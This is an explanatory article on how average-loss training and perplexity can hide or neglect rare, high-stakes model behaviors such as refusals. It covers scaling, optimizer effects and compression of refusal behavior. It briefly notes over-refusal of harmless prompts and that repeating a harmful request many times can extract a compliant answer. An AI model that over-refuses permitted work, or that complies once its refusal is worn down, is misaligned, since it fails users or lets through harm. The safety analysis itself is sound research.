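# Average-loss objectives and rare, high-stakes behaviors in language models

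## What an average loss records about a rare behavior

Developers train language models largely by reducing the average loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text, averaged over every word or piece of a word. They also use the average loss, or a closely related measure called perplexity, to check a finished model or a copy that takes less computing power to run. Some of the behaviors people care about most, such as declining to help someone build a weapon or admitting ignorance, take up very little text. A model can lose such a behavior almost entirely while the average loss hardly changes. Whether averaging also causes models to lose these behaviors is a separate and harder question.

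### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to each possible word. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%. To write a reply, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

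Training uses the same predictions. At each position in a large body of text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token that the model gave 90% costs about 0.1 nats, one that it gave 50% costs 0.7, and one that it gave 1% costs 4.6. For a text of $T$ tokens the average loss is

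$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower $L$. Every token carries the same weight $1/T$, whether it is a comma or the first word of a refusal.

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, $\exp(L)$, and lower values are better (*Jet-Long*, 2026). An average loss of 2.000 nats gives a perplexity of 7.389, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so it works best for comparing models that use the same one.

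An objective is the number that training minimizes, and a metric is a number that people use to judge the finished model. The average loss is used as both, which is one reason people confuse its faults as an objective with its faults as a metric.

Language models learn most of their refusal behavior late in training. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages: predicting web text (pretraining), predicting good answers to instructions, training on human preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. They illustrate the preference stage with a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply calls embezzlement a felony and declines, while the rejected one opens with advice on fake expense reports. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. A model can also decline harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal.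 *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that this happens especially when the wording resembles something risky.

### One token in ten thousand

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.000 nats on a test text in which one token in every 10,000 determines whether a refusal begins, and the refusal does begin each time. A change to the model then cuts the probability it assigns to each of those tokens from 90% to 1% and leaves every other prediction the same.

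| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting the refusal | 90% | 1% |
| Loss on the deciding token (nats) | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Average loss (nats) | 2.00000 | 2.00045 |
| Perplexity | 7.389 | 7.392 |

The loss on the deciding token rises by $\ln(0.90/0.01)$, about 4.5 nats. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.00045 nats. The model goes from refusing nine dangerous requests in ten to refusing one in a hundred, while its perplexity changes only in the third decimal place. In general, if a share $f$ of the tokens falls in probability from $p$ to $p'$, the average loss rises by $f\ln(p/p')$. The logarithm penalizes a bad miss heavily, but it cannot make up for a small $f$. To raise the average by even 0.01 nats here, the loss on the deciding token would have to rise by 100 nats, which means a probability below one in $10^{43}$.

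Small gains on other tokens can also cancel the rise. At an average loss of 2.000, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is 13.53%. If the same change to the model raised that figure to 13.54% on the other tokens, the average loss would fall slightly, and a developer watching only the average would record an improvement.

Putting the whole change on one token is a reasonable simplification, even though a refusal runs to a sentence or more, because the test program scores each token given the true text before it, not given what the model would have written. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that refusals in safety training data draw on a narrow vocabulary and reuse phrases such as "I'm sorry, but...". Once the test text has supplied the opening, even a model that would never start a refusal can probably predict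 much of the rest. The conclusion doesn't depend on this simplification. If the loss rose by 4.5 nats on each of twenty tokens in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.009 and perplexity would reach 7.456.

A much smaller change than the one in the table can flip the model's behavior. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 51% and the first token of a compliant answer has 49%, the model refuses every time. If those probabilities are swapped, the model complies every time, but the loss on the refusal's first token rises by only 0.04 nats, and the average over 10,000 tokens by 0.000004.

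All this assumes that the test text contains refusals, but often it contains none. *Jet-Long* measures perplexity on PG-19, a collection of old books, by scoring 1,024 tokens from each of 100 books after contexts of various lengths. This is a sensible test of whether a model uses a long context. But the books contain no requests to a chatbot, so a model could stop refusing altogether without the missing refusals affecting its PG-19 perplexity.

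Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a more extreme version of the dilution for the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. Their result covers a broad class of transformers, the network design behind most language models. If such a model copies every beginning of some endless string correctly and with near-certainty, then for every sufficiently long beginning there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly with an average loss close to zero. This happens because these networks respond almost identically to two long inputs that differ in very few places. The researchers tested a small purpose-built transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the average losses on the two strings drew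 together. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because that model sometimes tried to end its answer early. Refusing in a chat is a different task from copying the last bit of a long string, but the same arithmetic applies, because the limited loss from one wrong token is divided by a growing length.

Counting refusals on a set of harmful requests measures the behavior more directly than average loss does, but the refusal rate is still an average and leaves out some information. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* compared harmless prompts that a model rejected with close paraphrases that the same model accepted. Models with the same overall rate of false refusals could have these contradictions spread widely or confined to particular subjects.

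### Rare prompts and rare outputs

"Rare behavior" covers two situations, and evidence about one need not hold for the other. The notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the difference easy to state. They write the probability of seeing a prompt $c$ together with a response $r$ as

$$p(c, r) = \mu(c)\,p(r \mid c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is how often the prompt comes up and $p(r \mid c)$ is how likely the response is once it has. The product can be small because either factor is small.

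In a rare-prompt behavior, $\mu(c)$ is small and $p(r \mid c)$ is large. For example, few people make dangerous requests, but a well-trained model nearly always refuses them. A rare output is a response with small $p(r \mid c)$, such as a harmful answer that a model gives once in 100,000 tries to a prompt that may be ordinary.

When a behavior appears only on rare prompts, testers can measure it by writing those prompts themselves, provided they know what the prompts look like. With a few hundred harmful requests, they can tell whether a refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 1%, however rare such requests are in ordinary text. But a few hundred samples will almost never contain an output with a probability of one in 100,000, so researchers have to estimate such probabilities indirectly.

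The training signal is also much weaker for removing a rare harmful continuation than for learning a refusal the model rarely gives. When a refusal is in the data and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is 4.6 nats, so learning it can reduce the loss a great deal. If a model gives a harmful continuation a probability of one in 10,000, removing it and spreading its probability proportionally over the other continuations lowers the loss on the right one by only about 0.0001 nats. Even on a prompt that appears all the time, the log loss is therefore nearly the same at a failure rate of one in 10,000 as at one in a billion, although at a billion conversations a day the higher rate would produce 100,000 failures instead of one.

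### Hiding a loss and causing one

The metric claim is that average loss doesn't show when a model has lost a rare behavior. This is easy to confuse with the objective claim, which is that training on average loss causes the model to lose the behavior.

The arithmetic above shows that a model can lose refusals, or any other rare behavior, while its perplexity stays flat, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. There is some reason to expect that refusal doesn't closely track perplexity. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited refusals and harmful compliance across several model families and found that models within a family, across generations and sizes, resembled one another more than they resembled models from other families. The audit's explanation is that safety training after pretraining matters more than size alone. Larger models generally predict text better,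 so if that explanation is right, a developer can infer fairly little about what a model will refuse from how well it predicts text. The comparison is observational, though, and families differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The objective claim needs different evidence from the metric claim. If an engineer shrinks a chat model by rounding its weights, and the model stops refusing while its perplexity stays the same, that is an example of the metric claim. But it doesn't show anything about training on an average loss, because rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value doesn't minimize an average over text. To support the objective claim, an experimenter has to change the objective, keep the model and the data the same, and show that the rare behavior then survives.

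### The log-loss objection

The strongest objection to the objective claim comes from the mathematics of the loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) studies rules for scoring probabilistic forecasts, such as a 30% chance of rain. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies this result to language models, where only the data distribution minimizes the log loss.

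Splitting the expected loss by context shows what this means for rare behavior:

$$L(\hat p) = \sum_c \mu(c)\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the data's distribution over next tokens and $\hat p$ is the model's. $H$ is entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's, and it is zero only when the two match. No term can be negative, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the KL term is zero in *every* context that the data contain. A small $\mu(c)$ reduces how much the loss falls when the model gets that context right, but it doesn't change the optimum.

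The reward for learning a rare refusal isn't trivial either. If a refusal occurs once in every 10,000 tokens, a training run over a trillion tokens includes 100 million of them. The log loss also has its largest gradient where the model is most wrong. Its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the gradient's magnitude is about ten times as large when the refusal has a probability of 1% as when it has 90%.

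On this view, a model neglects a rare behavior only when there is a further cause. The model may be too small to fit everything, the data may contain too few examples, training may stop too soon, or the data may leave the behavior out.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report directly relevant experiments, mostly with image classifiers, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In their Waterbirds dataset, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network judges hair color, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 pictures. The researchers trained on the average loss in three ways: until the network fitted the data, with a strong penalty on large weights, and with an early stop. In the table, "worst group" means the combination of label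 and background, or of hair color and sex, on which the network did worst.

| Dataset and condition | Average accuracy, training data | Worst group, training data | Worst group, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 97.6% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, early stop | 86.2% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA, full training | 100.0% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
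| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.7% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, early stop | 91.3% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

The first row for each dataset supports the objection. With enough capacity and training time, networks trained on the average loss fitted even the rarest pictures. They still did badly on new pictures of the same kind, but this was a failure to generalize from few examples, and training on the worst group's loss instead did not reliably fix it.

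The penalized and early-stopped rows fit the objection less well. When the networks could not fit everything, accuracy fell most on the rare groups. The objective then mattered a lot. Under the same strong penalty, training on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss raised worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds pictures from 21.3% to 84.6%, with no fall in average accuracy. So the further cause and the use of the average both contributed. To see how they combine, suppose that a model has room for only one of two improvements. The first restores the refusal and saves 4.5 nats on one token in 10,000, which is 0.00045 nats per token on average. The second saves 0.001 nats on every token, so the average loss favors it by more than two to one.

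It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Sagawa and colleagues tried only one language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 78.6%, a much smaller shortfall. Language models also never reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable, so a high loss doesn't by itself show that a model lacks capacity. Still, real models have limited capacity and training time, and they can learn rare contexts last because those contexts have little weight in the average loss.

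Kalai and colleagues point out that a base model would make no errors if it matched an error-free training distribution exactly, but that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, they show that a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after training on the log loss.

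Veličković and colleagues prove that on the wrongly copied strings, the training gradient also shrinks to zero as length grows, so training does almost nothing to correct the errors on very long strings. The cause is again a limit of the network, which cannot tell two nearly identical long inputs apart. The result concerns strings that grow without end, so it doesn't show that the gradient vanishes on a refusal in a chat of ordinary length.

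The objection is weakest where the training data omit the behavior, because the formula sums only over contexts with $\mu(c)$ above zero. If a developer trains a chat model further on medical articles that contain no dangerous requests, the model's refusal rate on such requests doesn't affect the loss and can drift to any value. Strict propriety guarantees nothing in that case. Even when the data include dangerous requests, it doesn't guarantee good behavior. If one in ten of the replies to those requests complies, the perfect model also complies one time in ten.

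### Low stakes and high stakes

Good average behavior is enough for many purposes. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a low-stakes setting in which this holds. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's behavior over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain matters. For example, when users start asking new kinds of questions, the system may answer badly for a while, but developers train it on those questions and it recovers before the harm adds up.

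Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, $k$ the delay before new data can affect the system, and $T$ the number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall, compared with an ideal system, of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. With $\rho = k = 1$ and a million decisions, that is roughly 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per decision. If one decision could instead lose a million units, the permitted shortfall becomes a billion, which is far more than the million ordinary decisions are worth together, so the guarantee is no longer useful. Even in the low-stakes case, the bound is proven only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks, though Christiano argues that something similar should hold for them. He offers the low-stakes setting as a simpler problem to solve first and doesn't expect the real world to meet its assumptions.

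In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Retraining the car afterwards cannot undo the harm. In 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* observed that most experimental work on aligning powerful AI still aimed at good average performance in domains where no single action is catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training for the average can fail to control rare and very harmful events.

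Rare errors differ in how much harm they do, but log loss has no term for harm. If the model gave the right token the same probability in both cases, the loss is the same for a misspelled obscure place name as for a missing refusal. Some refusals fall well outside the low-stakes setting, since one complete answer to a request for a weapon design may be enough for the person who asked. A model that refuses 99% of the time has a nearly perfect loss of 0.01 nats on the deciding token, but if its answers are independent, someone who repeats the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one that complies.

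## How training on an average loss reaches rare words and skills last

Training can lower the average loss a long way before it improves the model's predictions in rare contexts. The order of learning matters because capacity and training time are limited, so the model may never learn what comes last.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a simple account of that order. They suppose that a network learns skills and facts in discrete units, called quanta, and learns the most useful ones first. "Quantization" in the title refers to these units, not to the term's usual meaning in machine learning, which is storing a model's weights at lower precision.

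### Skills in order of use

In the model, a network either has a unit or lacks it, and each prediction depends on at most one unit. Rank the units by how often predictions need them. The $k$th unit then comes up with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes them add up to one. Suppose that a prediction costs $b$ on average before the network has the unit it needs, and $a$ afterwards. A network with the first $n$ units still pays the extra $b-a$ whenever a prediction needs a later unit, so its expected loss is

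$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ with an integral, which equals $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The loss that further learning could remove is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the 1,000th unit comes up a millionth as often as the first. A network that has learned the first 1,000 units has removed 99.9% of the removable loss. If the next unit saves 4.5 nats each time it comes up, as restoring the refusal did in the earlier example, learning it lowers the average loss by less than 0.000003 nats.

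The units are learned in order of frequency here only because each one reduces the loss by the same amount per use. More generally, the order follows the total reduction, so a unit that reduced the loss ten times as much per use could be ten times rarer and keep its place.

The same ranking also predicts the effects of model size and training time. If each unit takes up a fixed number of weights, a network twice as large can learn twice as many units from the top of the list. If the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, then with $\alpha = 1$ the 1,000th unit takes a million times as long to learn as the first.

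Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to fit it. Each input held 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as common as the rarest. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and their average loss followed a power law. The subtasks followed this order less closely when the researchers varied the size of the network, possibly because its random starting weights influenced which subtasks it learned. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

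It is much less certain whether ordinary text has that structure. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. For six of the seven models, average loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the quantization model is right, $\alpha$ is also 0.083, and the frequencies fall far more gently than in the example above. The 1,000th unit comes up about one 1,800th as often as the first, and the units after it together account for more than half of all use. Each rare skill still accounts for very little on its own, but together the rare skills make up most of what is left to learn.

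To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same skill to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they describe the agreement as tentative. The test also measures only how often a small model uses skills it already has, so it can't confirm the order in which the model learned them.

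The loss on most individual tokens fits the discrete picture poorly, because it improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could mean that most tokens need several units, or that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. A power law in the average loss is also not strong evidence for a power law in skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which loss followed a power law on synthetic data, such as random walks on graphs, that had no explicit power-law structure.

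### Rare words and the optimizer

The assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still move at a useful speed.

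In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared gradient descent with Adam by training GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group, while gradient descent barely reduced it in the rarest ones.

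A simplified calculation shows why. Give each word $k$ its own weight $w_k$, with an ideal value of zero and a squared-error loss, and let $\pi_k$ be the word's frequency. Averaging multiplies the word's gradient by $\pi_k$, so after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ gradient descent leaves

$$w_k(t) = (1 - \eta\pi_k)^t\,w_k(0)$$

A step size of $1/\pi_1$ fits the most common word in one step, and a much larger one makes its weight overshoot and diverge. At $1/\pi_1$, a word that is a thousandth as common needs 693 steps to halve its error. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. The word's frequency $\pi_k$ then no longer affects the size of the update, so the model learns rare words as fast as common ones.

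Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect with images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The gap appeared even when every step used the full dataset, so it did not come from random batches leaving out rare classes.

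Both optimizers minimized the same average over the same data, so averaging can't be the whole cause of the delay. It does contribute, because it shrinks the rare word's gradient. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent. Imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent, which fits every class quickly if the inputs have almost nothing in common with one another. All of these results concern loss on the training data, so they don't show how well the models predicted rare words in new text.

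Rare words also differ from refusals in two ways. First, rare words together make up much of the data, so when gradient descent made slow progress on them, the average loss also fell slowly and the problem was visible. A single rare behavior has no such effect on the average. Second, a refusal usually begins with common words, such as "I'm sorry", in an uncommon context. A method that speeds up learning for the weights of rare words doesn't necessarily help a model learn to use common words in a rare situation.

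### Skills that share weights

The calculation above gave each word its own weight, but the skills of a real network share weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) model this in *Physics of Skill Learning*. In their Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of all the weights, and the network makes progress on a skill by moving its weights along that direction. When a common skill's gradient is much larger than a rare one's, it determines the sign of nearly every weight's update. Under sign descent, the network then makes almost no progress on the rare skill until it has nearly finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

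A test with four error terms of very different sizes reconciles this with the findings on rare words. Sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace when each had its own weight, but one after another when they shared weights.

Adam delays rare skills much less than plain gradient descent does. In the Geometry model with two skills, the time to learn the rarer one grew roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency under gradient descent. Under sign descent, it leveled off at about twice the time for the common skill, however rare the other skill was. Adam fell in between. In a small real network trained with Adam, a task that appeared a tenth as often as the common one took about twice as long to learn, whereas inverse proportion would predict ten times as long.

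Liu and colleagues simplify this further into the Domino model, in which a network learns skills strictly one at a time and each takes equally long. With $\alpha = 1$, the two accounts give very different learning times:

| Rank of skill | Frequency (first skill = 1) | Learning time, quantization model | Learning time, Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
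| 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The Domino column is an idealization, because its derivation assumes that each skill is far more common than the next. When Liu and colleagues reran the 500-subtask experiment with various settings of Adam, the results from the best-performing settings fell between the two predictions. Both models predict that rare skills are learned last, but they differ on whether a rare skill is learned late or, for practical purposes, never.

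A model may never learn some skills, however long it trains. When the Geometry model had more skills than weights, it failed to learn some of them, and on some it did worse than random guessing, because improving a common skill pushed the shared weights the wrong way for a rare one. In one small, artificial setup with 40 skills and 10 weights, the optimizer AdEMAMix reached a lower average loss than Adam. It did better on the skills that Adam had learned well but worse on the ones that Adam had learned badly.

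Liu and colleagues also changed the objective for GPT-2 Small, weighting each token by its own loss so that hard tokens counted for more. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 training steps gave the largest improvement. Doing it for longer shrank the benefit or slowed training. They think the likely reason is that some tokens are hard only because they are noise. They measured the benefit by average loss on held-out text, so the experiment doesn't show whether rare skills improved.

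### Prerequisites and unique data

The order in which a model learns skills depends on how they build on one another, as well as on how common they are. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization hypothesis typically treats skills as independent. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a network learned three equally common tasks, the third of which combined the answers to the other two. It learned the third as soon as it had mastered the others. When the researchers replaced the third task with one of the same kind that used unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it.

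In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) model the time to learn a skill as proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A rare skill can therefore be learned early if the network already has most of its parts. In their tests on equally complex logic tasks, networks generally learned the more common tasks sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When one task built on another, networks learned the simpler task first if the two were about equally common, but mostly learned the composite task first if it was five times as common.

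The amount of distinct data also limits what a network can learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a unit to learn that unit. With $\alpha = 1$, if that minimum is 1,000 examples and the data contain a billion, the network can learn roughly the first 780 units. With a hundred times as much data, it could learn only ten times as many. Under this assumption, repeating the same data doesn't help, because it adds no new examples of the units that were too rare.

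Developers increasingly train on the same text several times, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the number of passes for each. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula for predicting loss, adds separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that extra data should help small and large models equally. In the experiments, extra data helped large models more. The skills account predicts this result, because a small model has no room for the rare skills that the extra data would support.

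Xu and colleagues then wrote a formula based on the skills account, in which model size and distinct data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn. They fitted this formula and the Chinchilla law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used both to predict the runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats for their formula and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. This supports the skills account only indirectly, because they fitted average losses and did not identify any rare skill or test whether a model had learned it.

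### Sudden gains under a smooth average

If a network acquires skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 logic tasks of different frequencies. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical drop. The average alone would not have shown when the network learned any particular task.

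It is harder to know how to divide up the loss on natural text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits by how the loss on each had changed during training. The groups separated the digits by position but didn't isolate carrying. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

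They had more success when they also divided the loss by directions in weight space. For each token, their method estimates how much of the change in loss came from the weights moving in a given direction, then groups tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along it. In one of these groups, 97% of the tokens were carries. About 36% of the groups improved suddenly after the average loss had leveled off, while none of the groups based on the ordinary loss did.

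The researchers then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They found groups of tokens for particular grammatical patterns, including one for predicting "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. These groups showed sudden improvements along certain directions, but the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Reporting loss separately for each kind of text would therefore not necessarily have revealed these gains.

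A missing refusal doesn't stand out in the losses of individual tokens either. In the Pythia models, most tokens had a loss near zero, and most of the average came from tokens with losses between 3.5 and 6.9 nats. A refusal token with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats, about the same as many ordinary words the model failed to predict.

### From rare skills to refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals, so they don't show that models learn refusals last because refusals are rare in web text. Developers teach refusals mainly in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chat model, with data in which refusals are common.

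A behavior can be far more common in post-training data than in web text. Suppose a chatbot-style refusal begins once in every ten million tokens of web text. Suppose one in ten replies in the post-training data is a refusal, and replies average 200 tokens. A refusal then begins once in every 2,000 tokens of those replies, which makes it 5,000 times as common as in the web text. Its frequency rank in the web text is therefore a very poor guide to how well the model will learn it.

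Refusing may also be easy to learn by that point. A pretrained model can already recognize many requests for weapons and write an apology, so post-training mostly has to connect the two. In Minniti and colleagues' terms, $p$ is large and $\kappa$ is probably small. The formula for $L_n$ doesn't carry over directly, because some of post-training is preference training, which compares whole answers instead of using the average next-token loss. Models do learn most of their refusals late, but that is because developers schedule post-training last.

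The argument about rare skills applies better to unusual dangerous requests. If most safety examples are blunt requests in English, then requests in another language, or ones disguised as fiction, may have little weight in post-training. Recognizing a request as dangerous can also depend on a rare fact, such as what an obscure chemical is for, which the model may never have learned in pretraining. Such a model could refuse nearly every dangerous request in a standard test and still answer unusual ones.

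## Whether compressed models lose rare knowledge first

If a model learns rare knowledge late, it might also lose that knowledge early when compressed. Experiments on image classifiers mostly support this, but results for language models are mixed. Small models lost the meanings of rare words first, while larger ones usually lost a bigger share of their accuracy on popular facts than on obscure ones.

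### How quantization and pruning work

Developers usually store each weight of a language model as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces each number with one from a short list of allowed values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 allowed values, and a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, give the standard formula. A weight $w$ becomes an integer code $q$, which the program later turns back into an approximate weight $\hat w$:

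$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\big), \qquad \hat w = s(q - z)$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, the scale $s$ is the spacing between allowed values, and $z$ is the code that stands for zero. Clipping keeps the code within range. With $b = 4$, $s = 0.1$ and $z = 8$, a weight of 0.27 gets code 11, which decodes to 0.30. A weight of 1.20 is out of range, so it gets the highest code, 15, which decodes to 0.70. Programs usually give each small group of weights its own scale, so that one very large weight doesn't force a coarse spacing on all the others.

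Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also considers the size of the inputs each weight multiplies, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. ShortGPT removes the layers whose outputs are most similar to their inputs.

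Plain rounding and magnitude pruning need no text. Most other methods run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to find out which errors matter. Many quantization methods then try to minimize a reconstruction loss for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\widehat{W}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \widehat{W}X - WX \rVert_F^2$$

$W$ is the layer's original weight matrix, $\widehat{W}$ is the compressed one, and $X$ contains the layer's inputs on $n$ calibration tokens. The formula sums the squared differences between the layer's original and compressed outputs, then divides by $n$.

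Because this is an average over tokens, errors that matter only on rare tokens add very little to it. Suppose that one input to a layer is zero except on one token in 10,000, where its value is 5. An error of 0.3 in its weight changes the output by 1.5 on that token, which adds 0.000225 to the loss. For an input that is 1 on every token, an error of 0.015 adds the same amount. The method will therefore allow an error 20 times as large in the weight of the rarely used input.

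Two widely used methods reduce the reconstruction loss in different ways. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) compensates for rounding errors using an approximation of how errors in different weights combine. *AWQ* (2023) protects the most important inputs. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), AWQ uses calibration text to find inputs with unusually large or variable values, then enlarges the matching weights before rounding, which makes their rounding errors relatively smaller.

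### What the calibration text protects

Calibrated methods, unlike plain rounding, minimize an average over text, so averaging could both cause them to lose rare knowledge and hide that loss.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, come close to testing this. They used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and varied only the 128 calibration passages. The table gives the share of its original test scores that the model kept.

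| Calibration text | General | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Equal parts general, commonsense, code and math | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Mostly code | 58.1% | 59.8% | 21.8% |

When compressed with web text for calibration, the model lost nearly all of its ability to code. When code made up a quarter of the calibration text, the model kept about half of that ability, and its general score barely fell. A developer who looked only at two commonsense tests would have missed this, because the average score on them varied by just 2.85 points across four choices of calibration text.

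Web text probably mostly failed to protect the coding ability rather than damaging it, since magnitude pruning, which uses no text, kept only 1.2% of that ability. The choice of text also mattered much less with Wanda, where the balanced mixture raised the code score from 1.3% to 14.7%. Removing 60% of the weights is also severe pruning. At 30% sparsity with SparseGPT, the model kept 93% of its scores overall with web text and 98% with the mixture. The experiment shows that the text used to compute the average can affect which abilities survive pruning, but it doesn't show that this holds for narrow behaviors, because coding is a broad ability.

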